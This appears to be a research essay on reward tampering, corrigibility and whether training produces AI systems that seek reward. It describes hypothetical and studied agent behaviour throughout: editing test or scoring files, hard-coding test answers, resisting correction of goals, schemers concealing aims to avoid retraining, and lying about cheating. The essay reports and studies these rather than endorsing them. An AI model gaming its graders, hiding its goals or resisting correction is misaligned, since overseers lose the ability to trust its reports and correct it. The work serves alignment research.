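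The standard agent changes its reward function so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both. An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour, leaves the function alone, as the theory predicts. But it also prevents the function from being corrected, by walking around the person who would correct it, and keeps gathering rocks.

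Another design judges outcomes by its present reward function but plans as if that function would always guide its actions. It takes the direct route past the person, gets corrected, and gathers diamonds. This design is close to the ignorant agent of the 2016 paper. Ignoring possible changes to its reward function exposes an agent to accidents, but also makes it easy to correct. It would not guard that function against a hacker, and it can behave inconsistently, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds.

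The prediction that a foresighted agent will only want to preserve its function depends on three assumptions: that nobody else can react to the function, that changing it reveals nothing about how the world works, and that rewards depend on the state of the world rather than on the function. The first assumption fails in Shulman's revenge case, where the agent changes its goals so that others will see the new ones. The second could fail if an agent altered its function to learn from the user's reaction.

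Everitt and Hutter point out that if an easily corrected agent builds other agents to do its work, correcting its reward function leaves theirs unchanged. *Corrigibility* means willingness to accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) therefore defines a goal as *recursively corrigible* only if an agent with that goal accepts updates to it, and any agents the goal gives it reason to create have recursively corrigible goals too. The paper treats an agent's incentive to change its own goal as a separate fault, and tests for it by removing any gain that comes from having a different goal. If this changes which actions are best, the original goal encouraged tampering.

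Designers can also give the agent a goal that allows for error. A *direct learning* agent tries to satisfy the reward function that people intended, and treats what they tell it as evidence about that function. In the grid, it goes straight to the person if it trusts the correction. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may put too much weight on getting information, and might forcibly interrogate a user. It may also ignore a sound correction if its designers gave it wrong assumptions about when feedback is reliable.

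In a second design, the agent works out what reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the person and staying there, and then maximises that function. It gains nothing by manipulating the person, because the manipulation would not have happened under the safe policy. But it may ignore a correction that people made only because of what it actually did.

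These designs differ from an agent whose goals change as it learns. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that a realistic agent of that sort would want to stop learning, since its present function gives no weight to later ones. The direct learner keeps one goal throughout and revises only its beliefs about what that goal requires. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a related result for agents that are uncertain about their own values: under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values has positive expected utility. Unlike an agent certain of a mistaken goal, such an agent has a reason by its present standards to let its values develop.

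### Utility defined over a modelled world

Scoring by the present reward function does not help if the agent can feed that function false inputs. A self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS falsely show that it has arrived. In a third version of the grid, the agent can attach fake diamonds to its own field of view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward function stays the same, but it counts the fakes as diamonds. This is the delusion-box problem again, and solving it requires a goal that refers to more than what the agent sees.

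Daniel Dewey proposed part of an answer in 2011, the *observation-utility maximiser*. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe it as an agent that uses its own function to calculate the utility of a predicted future, instead of predicting what reward it will receive. They say that designers can keep trying new strategies to stop an advanced reinforcement-learning agent from wireheading and the agent will work against each one, but that this problem disappears with Dewey's design.

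Dewey's agent can start without a complete utility function. It weighs several candidates by how probable they are, given what it has seen. If it gives 60% probability to a function that scores a plan at 10 and 40% to one that scores it at 0, it values the plan at 6. Its designers specify how evidence changes those probabilities.

Demski and Garrabrant do not think this settles the matter, because the agent may still be able to manipulate the thing the function refers to. If its task is to satisfy people, it might want to give them a drug that made them easier to satisfy. It would not be deceiving itself about whether they were satisfied.

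In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) starts from how his own motives seem to work. He can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He is evaluating his mental model of the dogs rather than anything he can see or hear. Watching a film changes his model of a make-believe world but not his beliefs about the dogs. Because he cares about their welfare, he has reason to avoid delusions about them.

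An agent built this way first learns a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations, then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where each z is a possible history of the hidden states of the world. For the coding agent, suppose that the only hidden fact that matters is whether the bug is gone, worth 1 if it is and 0 if not. After an honest fix that passes fresh tests, the agent might be 95% sure that the bug is gone, which gives a utility of 0.95. If it edits the test script so that every test appears to pass, its history includes the edit, and it knows that the result is no evidence. If it thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance that the bug was gone, its utility stays at 0.05.

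This works only if the utility function takes the agent's actions into account as well as its observations, because the screen looks the same in both cases and only the record of the agent's actions differs.

Designers of Hibbard's agents face a new difficulty because they must describe what the agent should care about before it has learned a model that represents those things. They might supply pictures and descriptions of people, which the agent would match to structures in its model. Hibbard admits that a description may match nothing, and that the approach will not work in every conceivable environment. He uses two worked examples, not a general proof, to show that his agents avoid self-delusion.

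Everitt and colleagues find another problem when they combine Hibbard's idea with a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input. One model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models and the reward function still uses the first number, it will encourage the opposite behaviour. A foresighted agent would therefore resist improvements to its understanding of the world unless its reward function changed to match. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could gain by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Designers no longer have to worry about fake diamonds on the lens, but they do have to work out how the agent's model represents diamonds.

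### The experience machine and the refused drug

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He thought people's reluctance to plug in shows that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the question to machines: "An RL agent would enter, but a utility agent would not." An RL agent is a reinforcement learning agent, and a utility agent, such as Hibbard's, cares about the state of its environment.

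Drugs are a more ordinary example. Many people believe that heroin would give them intense pleasure and that they would probably want more, yet they never try it. They judge that future by what they care about now, such as their children or their work, and the predicted pleasure does not outweigh these. In the 2016 paper's terms, they behave like realistic agents. They satisfy premise 2 (knowledge) but not premise 3 (motivation).

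However, a refusal can have other causes. Someone may decline heroin because it is illegal or could kill them, and a pure pleasure-seeker who plans far ahead might refuse for the same reasons. Someone may stay out of the experience machine because they doubt it would work. These people would resemble Cohen's cautious maximiser, which leaves its reward channel alone only because interference is too risky.

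People also give in to the temptation to trigger their own rewards artificially. Everitt and colleagues mention patients with electrodes in their brains who showed effects like those in the rats that pressed a lever instead of eating, and they describe virtual reality as partly a way of fooling our own reward functions. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a similar complaint about Omohundro, who cites the human wish for self-improvement in support of his theory. It argues that people who have no such wish should count against the theory.

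The comparison also leaves unclear what a person's reward function is. It might be a brain signal that strengthens habits, a feeling of pleasure, or whatever the person prefers, as shown by their choices. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) warns that treating a person's utility function as a reward function confuses reward with value. If the two are treated as the same, anyone who refuses heroin must have found refusing more rewarding, so the example could not distinguish wanting reward from wanting anything else.

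People may have reasons to keep their goals that an artificial agent lacks. The commenters on the timing problem discuss Gandhi, who would refuse to become willing to murder. Southan points out that a person who believes murder is wrong has a moral reason to keep that attitude, and that losing a goal can make a person's life go worse. So the human examples show that a mind can understand a source of reward and turn it down, but they are weak evidence of how often artificial systems will do the same.

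### What reflection does to the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent has its original ten tests and can foresee the result of every option. If it wants the reported number to be high, reflection would lead it to edit the scoring file whenever doing so would produce a higher number than special-casing the tests. It would also resist any attempt to change that goal.

An agent that wants a high score under the current scoring rule leaves the scoring file alone, because editing the file would not help its code pass under that rule. But it still special-cases the tests, because that rule scores special-casing higher than an honest fix. An agent can fully protect its reward function and still hack it, because reflection does not correct the mismatch in premise 1.

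Only an agent that wants the bug gone prefers the honest fix, and even this agent needs to judge outcomes by its present goal. If it judged them by whatever it would want later, it could do best by making itself content with any program. It also has to recognise which actions would change its goals or spoil its evidence about the bug. Greater intelligence should make it better at recognising them, but does not determine whether the agent's goal refers to the bug, the scoring rule or the reported number, or whether the agent judges by its present goal or a later one.

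## Whether training produces a system that wants reward

An agent that judges plans by its present goals will protect whatever goals it has, so its behaviour depends on where those goals came from. Ring and Orseau, Cohen, and Everitt specified their agents' goals directly, whereas a language model acquires its goals, to the extent it has any, through training. Premise 3 (motivation) is true of a language model only if training tends to produce systems that choose actions because the grader rewards them.

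### What an update strengthens

A policy-gradient update shifts the policy's parameters, for every action in an attempt, in proportion to

(R − R̄) · ∇θ log π(a | s)

The score R is only a multiplier that determines how far the parameters move, and whether they move towards the actions in the attempt or away from them. The update therefore strengthens or weakens whatever in the network made those actions likely. It cannot directly strengthen an action the policy has never tried, however well that action would have scored.

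An experiment in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) shows the multiplier's effect. Some copies of a language model usually received a reward when they gave one particular sequence of answers, and rarely otherwise. Each copy had a twin that received the same rewards, episode by episode, whatever it answered. The first group gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes, and the twins gave it in 634. The same rewards taught the sequence only to the copies whose rewards depended on their answers.

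The update also strengthens a language model's chain of thought. Suppose a model sorts names correctly after writing "the user has customers in France, so I should handle accents". The update makes that thought more likely. If the model had written "the hidden tests probably include accents", the update would have strengthened that thought instead. Both answers get the same score, so what training reinforces depends partly on what the model was already inclined to think.

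### Turner's case against reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimisers. By his definition, a reward optimiser reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. He later specified that he meant policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world.

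His main example is a robot that puts trash in a can. Each time it succeeds, a person presses a button that triggers an update to the robot's network. At that moment, the network is processing the trash, the can and the robot's arm, so the update strengthens routines such as "if there is trash in the centre of the picture, grab it". With enough updates, these routines steer the robot towards a tidy room in many situations.

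Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, and that it could press the button itself. It can predict that doing so would make it press the button more often in future. Turner sees no reason it would want that, since training has strengthened its thoughts about trash but never thoughts about obtaining updates. The robot also has a reason to leave the button alone, because if it spends its time pressing the button, it will put away less trash. Omohundro's chess robot reasons the same way, but Turner also explains how training could give a system a goal worth protecting before the system knows that reward exists.

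Turner disputes the argument that, because training selects for high reward, enough training should produce systems that want it. He notes that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't mainly aim to do that. He also points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the trash can is the only red object in the room, robots that want reward, want the trash put away, or want to bring trash to red things will all score the same.

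Højmark and colleagues mention a real case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. The example supports Turner's claim that reward need not become the agent's goal, but it is not very reassuring, because the agent did not learn the intended goal either.

Textbooks also contain proofs that certain reinforcement-learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these proofs depend on conditions that no real agent meets, such as trying every action in every situation. A robot that did so would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, they would imply that a person must eventually travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug, even though someone who never tries the drug never has the habit reinforced.

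Turner accepted that reward could become a goal. He thought that some people value pleasure for its own sake, and he expected capable agents to have a weaker, secondary interest in reward. He also accepted that a robot that hit the reward button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, so he advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot could predict what pressing it would do.

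### How tampering can arise without that goal

Leo Gao, who led the over-optimisation experiments, replied in September 2022 that accidents like this one matter more than Turner's argument suggests. He agreed that training does not generally produce policies that aim at reward, but denied that this makes tampering unlikely.

Gao argued that it is unclear what "wanting reward" could mean in a real machine, which has a program that computes the score, a register that stores it and transistors that make up the register. A policy trained to put trash in a can could aim to fill the can, to replace the program or to put a large number in the register. All of these are goals about the physical world. Training favours the highest-scoring policy it finds, and a policy that sets the register directly scores extremely well. Training can therefore produce an agent that tampers with its reward without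 having any concept of reward.

How likely training is to produce a system that wants reward depends heavily on whether tampering ever occurs during training. Suppose that one in a million of the coding agent's attempts accidentally overwrites the scoring file with a perfect score. In 100,000 attempts, there is about a 10% chance of this happening at least once. In ten million attempts, it should happen about ten times, and each time the update makes further tampering more likely. Gao concluded that the outcome depends on how powerful the training algorithm is, how easy tampering is to carry out, and which policies the network learns most readily.

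Some training setups can reinforce reward hacking without a rare accident. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) analyses a model that answers a question, grades its own answer from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. A model that grades imperfect work honestly receives less reward than one that always writes 1. Training would therefore reinforce inflated grades even if the model never considered why it was giving them.

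Gao explains addiction in a similar way. He treats the brain's reward circuitry as a training algorithm and the rest of the brain as the policy it trains. People who foresee what a drug would do to them can avoid it and so keep their existing goals. If someone takes the drug without foreseeing this, the circuitry may change what they want.

Turner and Gao therefore disagree less about the robot's motives than about whether it understands the button before first pressing it. If it understands the button first, it can avoid it, and training has no presses to reinforce. If it presses the button first, training may make pressing a habit before the robot has a reason to resist. This second outcome would be more likely with an algorithm that searched for high-scoring behaviour than with one that only made small changes to what the policy already does.

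### Systems that do aim at reward

Turner's argument does not cover systems that choose actions by predicting reward. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess, searches through possible moves and favours those it predicts will lead to a win, which is what it is rewarded for. Best-of-n sampling generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is reasonable to say that both procedures optimise reward. But AlphaZero searches only through legal moves, and these do not include changing the program that records who won.

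Critics also argue that a policy-gradient method can train a network that learns to pursue reward on its own. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 more often than the other. If the left lever is better during training, a simple network that receives no information about past rewards will learn to pull it. If the right lever then becomes better, the network will keep pulling the left one until further training corrects it.

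A network that receives its past choices and rewards as input can do better. Suppose the levers sometimes swap during training, and the better one gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. A failure is four times as likely on the worse lever, so each failure multiplies the odds that a swap has happened by four. If the odds of a swap were 1 to 1,000, five failures in a row raise them to about even, because 4⁵ is 1,024. Training rewards networks that act on this sort of calculation, so a network can learn to change levers after several failures, and can still do so once its parameters are fixed.

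The example shows that a training algorithm that does no planning can still produce a system that tracks reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. It applies most directly to agents that see their scores or carry a record of them between tasks. An ordinary language model does not see its score during training. The example doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because getting the reward is the whole task in this game.

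### What language models know before reinforcement learning

One step in Turner's original argument depended on the order in which a system learns things. He assumed that thoughts about reward could become a system's main motive only if they appeared early in training. But a system at that stage knows nothing about reward, and by the time it learns about reward, training has already given it other goals.

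In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner withdraws this step. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its first reinforcement-learning update, so it could produce the thought "this answer would probably get a high reward" from the beginning. Turner says an update could strengthen that thought. He says he did not understand this in 2022, although his earlier essay noted that he had not analysed language models.

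Turner gives two other reasons for now considering reward optimisation more likely. Models learn from text that describes clever AI systems as always trying to get reward, and a model that considers itself a clever AI system may act as the text describes. He also thinks developers could easily make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

He still maintains that reward is not a system's goal by definition, and that reward functions in practice do not represent goals. In his view, they reinforce some behaviour and discourage other behaviour rather than measure how good each outcome is. He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal, but he is less confident than he was and has proposed a test that could prove him wrong. He regards the hard-coded test answers common in recent models as specification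 gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about.

Some commenters on the 2025 essay thought recent models fall between Turner's categories. One suggested that models such as o3 want to "solve the task", and that their idea of a solved task is closer to what the grader checks than to what the user intended. Such a model might interfere with the testing code without caring about the reward number stored in the computer's memory. The commenter worried that if this tendency grew, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward optimisation.

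Another commenter asked why the distinction matters, since a model in use will normally have no reward signal to overwrite. One answer is that the two motives call for different precautions. Developers have to secure the machine that computes the reward if a model is trying to raise the number itself, but better tests would help more if it is trying to pass the tests. Commenters also noted that future models may keep learning while people use them, and would then still have a reward signal to protect.

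### Motives that score well

Turner starts from the thoughts a system already has and asks which ones training will strengthen. The *behavioural selection model*, which appeared in December 2025, is instead a way to work out which motives would do best under training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) summarises it. A motive's *fitness* is how much it ends up influencing the system's behaviour in deployment, when people put the system to use. Under the model, three families of motives could have close to the highest possible fitness.

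| Family | What the system aims at | How it might lead the coding agent to special-case the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Being selected, or something that closely leads to it, such as reward | "This will get the highest score" |
| Schemers | Something they could achieve by having influence after training | "A high score will get me deployed, and then I can pursue my own plans" |
| Mixtures of narrower drives | Many different things, each suited to some situations | "When a test compares fixed values, return those values" |

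Fitness-seekers, schemers and systems with narrow drives would behave in nearly the same way during training, so their scores would not distinguish them. Redwood Research argues that fitness-seekers and schemers have the advantage of simplicity. Each has a single goal that applies everywhere, so updates from many different tasks could strengthen the same pattern of thought, whereas a narrow drive is reinforced only in the situations it suits.

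Schemers need the extra reasoning that a high score is worthwhile only because it helps with a later plan. This reasoning makes no difference to what a schemer should do during training, so it could weaken from lack of use and leave a system that just seeks high scores. This is a reason to expect fitness-seekers more often than schemers, but Redwood Research does not regard either outcome as certain.

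The model covers mixtures in the least detail, which is a weakness because Turner's theory suggests training would produce them. The three families may also fail to cover a system's motives if training usually stops well short of the highest possible fitness. Developers can change which motives score well. In *inoculation prompting*, for example, they tell a model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. A model that wants to follow instructions can then exploit the tests and score as highly as one that wants reward.

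### Reward as an end or as a means

In the behavioural selection model, a fitness-seeker that wants reward for its own sake is a terminal reward-seeker. A schemer is an instrumental reward-seeker, which might want reward, for example, to prevent developers from changing its goals. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seekers, since both act on what they believe the grader rewards. They also count a system that seeks the approval of a monitor outside training. By their definition, a model can be a reward-seeker when it writes code but not when it chats.

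Terminal and instrumental reward seekers should behave differently once a grader can no longer affect anything the instrumental seeker cares about. Suppose the coding agent learns that its developers have finished training it and can no longer change it. If it wanted high scores only to avoid retraining, it now has no reason to please a grader. A terminal seeker still wants reward, but there may be no reward to get, and it is unclear what it would do then.

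Redwood Research suggests that some systems that want reward for its own sake would act as though they were still in training, no matter how strong the evidence that training had ended. Training might slightly favour this, because a system that wrongly concludes that training is over could stop trying and lose reward. This effect would be weak if systems rarely made that mistake.

In principle, developers could tell terminal and instrumental reward seekers apart by giving the system full control of its own training on an isolated computer and truthfully telling it so. A system that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it expects to be retrained afterwards. A schemer should refuse, because accepting would expose it. Redwood Research calls this an "honest test" and concedes that the system may not believe the offer.

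*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) argues that nobody can currently tell whether the late o3 checkpoint sought reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Whenever a task touched on reward, the checkpoint reasoned at such length about what its developers wanted it to think that its reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

One commenter argued that a schemer would not reveal itself by openly following hints about reward, as this checkpoint did, so the checkpoint was probably seeking reward on the current task. The post's author answered that a schemer would have risked little by following the hints, because developers were unlikely to retrain a model extensively over such minor misbehaviour. This answer is persuasive, but it shows only that the behaviour is compatible with scheming.

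### Targets close to reward

"Reward" can also refer to several targets that usually coincide. The most familiar is reward on the current episode. An episode consists of all the actions that share one score, so a conversation can contain more than one. For instance, developers might ask the coding agent afterwards whether it cheated and score its answer only for honesty. An agent that wants reward on the current episode could cheat on the code and then admit it, because each choice raises the score it is pursuing at the time.

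An agent that wants reward for every copy of itself might instead lie about the cheating, so that developers wouldn't fix the tests and other copies could keep exploiting them. The lie would lose it reward on the question about honesty, so training could gradually change this goal or teach the agent to hide it. Training would have this effect only if what happens in one episode affects others. If episodes are completely separate, the two goals could score equally well.

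An agent could also have a narrower target than the episode. In basic policy-gradient training, each action is reinforced according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return, so an agent that wants a high return on its current action behaves exactly like one that wants a high reward for the episode.

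If designers score actions individually, an agent that wants the highest total score for an episode can behave differently from one that wants the highest score for its current action. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0, so that each action's return is just its own score. A reviewer gives −1 to a suspicious command that would let a later command collect +10 by tampering. The first agent would run the suspicious command for a total gain of 9, but the second would refuse because the +10 goes to a different action. Redwood Research thinks agents of the second kind might be less likely to take control from people, since that would be nearly impossible with a single action, but warns that they might still find ways to cooperate across actions.

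Redwood Research also describes *influence-seekers*, which want to determine how the system behaves in deployment and will give up reward if necessary. In an honest test, an influence-seeker would leave its reward alone to avoid retraining. If developers repeatedly remove systems that grab reward openly, they may select for influence-seekers, which are much harder to detect. An influence-seeker would not satisfy premise 3 as stated, but might still be dangerous.

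### When two motives earn the same reward

If two motives earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start has an advantage. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple policy that chooses among a few options. Geodesic, a research organisation, shows that the average update to an option's parameter is proportional to

π_i (r_i − r̄)

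where π_i is the option's current probability, r_i its reward and r̄ the average reward. Two options with the same reward have the same advantage over the average, but the more common one gets the larger update because the policy tries it more often.

The options can also stand for motives. Suppose a model starts by helping the user in 20% of attempts, seeking reward in 10% and working ineffectively in 70%. The first two always succeed and the third always fails. Under these equations, by the time the model succeeds in 99% of attempts, it is motivated by helping in about 93% of all attempts and by reward in about 6%. The ratio of helping to reward-seeking has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1, although the reward function scored both equally. If reward-seeking had started at 20% and helping at 10%, the final figures would be reversed.

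These figures describe the average path of training. Real training uses a limited number of attempts, so if the two motives start out equally common, luck in the first few updates can decide which one becomes dominant. An initial lead also matters less when the two motives earn different rewards. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts solve 80% of tasks and a hack always succeeds. A model that rarely hacks at first will learn the honest solution, but it switches to the hack with enough further training.

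This makes Turner's concession more important. If a model had no thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning, its starting share of reward-seeking would be zero, and training would have nothing to amplify. A language model starts with some share, which may be small and which developers can try to reduce before reinforcement learning. Geodesic presents its equations as aids to intuition, not as evidence that large language models behave this way.

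### When thinking about reward gives an advantage

A motive that starts with a small share can still win if it works better, or if many tasks reinforce it. *Physics of RL* (2026) studies this with a deliberately simple model. On a given task, or *environment*, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or does not. The expected reward is

p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability of reward-seeking, s is the success rate when the system seeks reward, and l is the *local skill*, its success rate when it does not. Training can raise the expected reward by changing any of the three. To keep them between 0 and 1, the model makes each an S-shaped function of an underlying parameter, and training pushes each parameter in proportion to its effect on expected reward.

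Suppose 1% of attempts involve reward-seeking, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 40%. If all three parameters learn equally fast, the initial pushes are as follows.

| What training changes | Formula for the push | Initial value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward-seeking, p | p(1 − p)(s − l) | 0.00198 |
| Skill when seeking reward, s | p·s(1 − s) | 0.0024 |
| Local skill, l | (1 − p)·l(1 − l) | 0.2376 |

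Training pushes 120 times as hard on local skill as on reward-seeking, even though reward-seeking works better, mainly because 99% of the attempts exercise local skill. In a single environment, local skill rises to 60% while the share of reward-seeking stays near 1%. By then reward-seeking no longer has an advantage, and training begins to discourage it.

*Physics of RL* identifies two ways reward-seeking can still win in a single environment. It may start with a large advantage that local skill is slow to erase, or skill at exploiting the grader may improve fast enough to overtake local skill.

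Training on many environments can also favour reward-seeking, if thinking about reward in one environment makes the system think about it in the others. Suppose this habit transfers completely and the skills do not transfer at all. With 120 environments, the combined push on reward-seeking initially equals the push on local skill, but that is not enough for reward-seeking to take over. Solving the equations from these numbers shows its share rising only to about 1.6% before local skill catches up. Reward-seeking needs about 300 environments to take over.

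The number depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start. The ratio between the two pushes is

l(1 − l) / (p(s − l))

so if the initial share were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would take 1,200 environments to equalise them. *Physics of RL* finds the same pattern when it runs its model to the end of training: the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments it needs. In more complicated simulations, with up to 10,000 environments that differ in how similar they are to one another, more variety again favours reward-seeking. This holds if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills do.

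If local skill transferred as completely as the habit of reward-seeking, adding environments would multiply both pushes equally and the ratio would stay at 120. Thinking about graders plausibly transfers well, since asking what the tests will check is useful for many kinds of program. But general programming skill also transfers between programs.

### Assumptions and criticisms of the toy model

The model assumes that each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that a single number can describe the tendency to seek reward, and that the effects of different environments add up. It also assumes that a system can reach perfect scores with or without thinking about reward, and that training covers all the environments at once. According to *Physics of RL*, introducing harder environments later gives similar results.

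Its least realistic assumption is that the skills used with and without reward-seeking are separate. A coding agent that gets better at Python should be able to use that skill whether or not it is thinking about the grader. *Physics of RL* suggests a version in which reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skill but not the reverse, which would make reward-seeking more likely to dominate.

One commenter objected that the model leaves out the resources a system needs to learn and use skills. If thinking about reward lets a system do well everywhere without learning a separate skill for each task, training would favour it because it saves resources. But if the system still needs those skills to satisfy the grader, thinking about reward uses extra resources, and training might remove it.

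The same commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also generalises across many environments without being a form of reward-seeking. The author agreed, and guessed that most of the abstract reasoning developers want generalises in the same way. The model therefore explains why training on varied tasks would favour general habits, but not why it would favour thinking about reward in particular. Asking what the user wants is equally general, and should work about as well wherever the grader rewards what the user wants. Thinking about the grader therefore has a clear advantage mainly where the grader rewards something else, as sometimes happens according to premise 1 (mismatch).

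Another commenter argued that the model's definition of reward-seeking conflates whether the system plans ahead with whether it treats the grader as something it can change. Suppose an AI health adviser is rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might plan to replace the reward signal with a huge number, or it might leave the signal alone and plan to force the user to exercise constantly. A system that doesn't plan could also drift into either behaviour if training reinforced small accidents.

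Earlier in the same exchange, the *Physics of RL* author said he was not trying to separate good outcomes from bad ones, and that even an adviser that suggested sensible exercise could be a reward-seeker. So nobody could tell from a high value of p whether the coding agent would edit the scoring file, special-case the tests or fix the bug.

Nobody has yet checked the model's central quantities against a real training run, and its author thinks existing runs are too complicated for this. *Physics of RL* proposes building small language models for which thinking about reward gives a known advantage, and training them to do it often enough to study. Researchers would then apply reinforcement learning, first on single environments and then on several together, to measure whether the habit of thinking about reward carries over to new tasks better than ordinary skills do.

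## Experiments on whether models act on what they believe is rewarded

Toy models can suggest when training would produce reward-seeking, but researchers have to examine real models to find out whether it did. This is difficult because a model that pursues reward usually behaves the same way as one that pursues what its developers want.

### Why watching a model is not enough

Suppose one coding agent aims to do what its developers want, while another aims for a high score. If the tests reward only real fixes, both agents will fix each bug, and their records will be identical however many such tasks the developers set.

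Developers can often expose a wrong goal by changing the situation. If an agent has learned to run right because the coin is always on the right, they can move the coin and continue training. This remedy doesn't work for reward-seeking, because whenever the grader's scores conflict with what the developers want, an agent that follows the grader scores higher. Training on those cases would strengthen the motive the developers wanted to remove.

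Bad behaviour doesn't prove that a model is seeking reward either, since it may hard-code answers in a lookup table out of habit or because it misunderstood the task. The chain of thought helps, but a model that writes "this will get a high reward" may only mean that it expects to do well. A model can also aim at the grader without writing about it. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So although OpenAI reported that o3's written reasoning about graders increased over training, we can't tell from this how often the model acted on such thoughts.

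Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore ask how a model would behave if it believed the grader rewarded something else. An agent that follows the grader should change its behaviour, while one that follows its developers should do so only if its beliefs about what they want also change.

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to put a statement in the prompt. The researchers added a note to short Python tasks saying that the grader favoured one coding style and another party favoured the opposite. This method worked on models they had instructed to favour a particular party, and the researchers used it to find that both an early and a late o3 checkpoint leaned towards the grader.

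But the notes could not show which checkpoint had the stronger preference. Models often ignored the note unless a second instruction told them to think about it, and the size of the effect depended on where in the prompt the note appeared. The late checkpoint was also less responsive to instructions in general, which would reduce its measured preference whatever its motives. A model that recognises a test may also give the answer it thinks the testers want, as some models' distrust of such notes had already shown.

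### Planting opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a method that changes beliefs through training instead. *Synthetic document finetuning* means training a model further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that treat some claim as true. Their documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it, so the model cannot simply copy behaviour described in them.

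The researchers tried to plant one belief at a time without changing the model's other beliefs, but failed. They took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about a fictional European Union rule that requires a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want its code to comply with EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader rewards may conclude that users want it too, and do it for their sake.

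The solution is to train the model to believe that the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a one-line *list comprehension* or with a *for-loop* that adds the items one by one. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy trains on documents in which these preferences are swapped. Each copy sees about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, which do not mention anyone's preferences.

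The measure is the *log-odds gap*

Δ = logit R(G: f, D: not f) − logit R(G: not f, D: f)

where R is the share of programs that have the feature f (here, comprehensions), G is the grader and D is the opposing party. The first term comes from the copy that believes the grader rewards f, and the second from the copy that believes the opposite. The logit of R is log(R/(1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds.

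If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 40%, the gap in log-odds is 1.4 − (−0.4) = 1.8, in the grader's favour. A negative gap would favour the users. A gap of zero could mean that the two parties have equal influence or that neither has any. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler version, the difference between the rates, which here is 40 percentage points. Log-odds are more useful when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move.

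The researchers repeated the procedure with two other style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. None of these choices makes a program more correct. They tested cases where the grader conflicted with users, with OpenAI's leadership, which represented the developer, and with the fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least to the model.

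### Does the method find a motive that is known to be there?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has released: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. When they asked each version directly what it optimised for, 99%, 82% and 94% of the answers, respectively, named the party it was trained to please.

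On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the intended party in every pairing. For the version that pleased the grader, the gap in the use of comprehensions was 81 points when users were the opposing party. On three other coding evaluations, however, the version that pleased users leaned slightly towards the grader.

The researchers point out that the original model leaned towards the grader on all four evaluations and that training moved it towards users on each one. This defence is reasonable, but it suggests that the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at identifying which party the model follows overall. The documents could also be biased towards one party by accident, for instance if those about that party were more believable, and this would distort a single measurement more than a comparison between two versions of a model.

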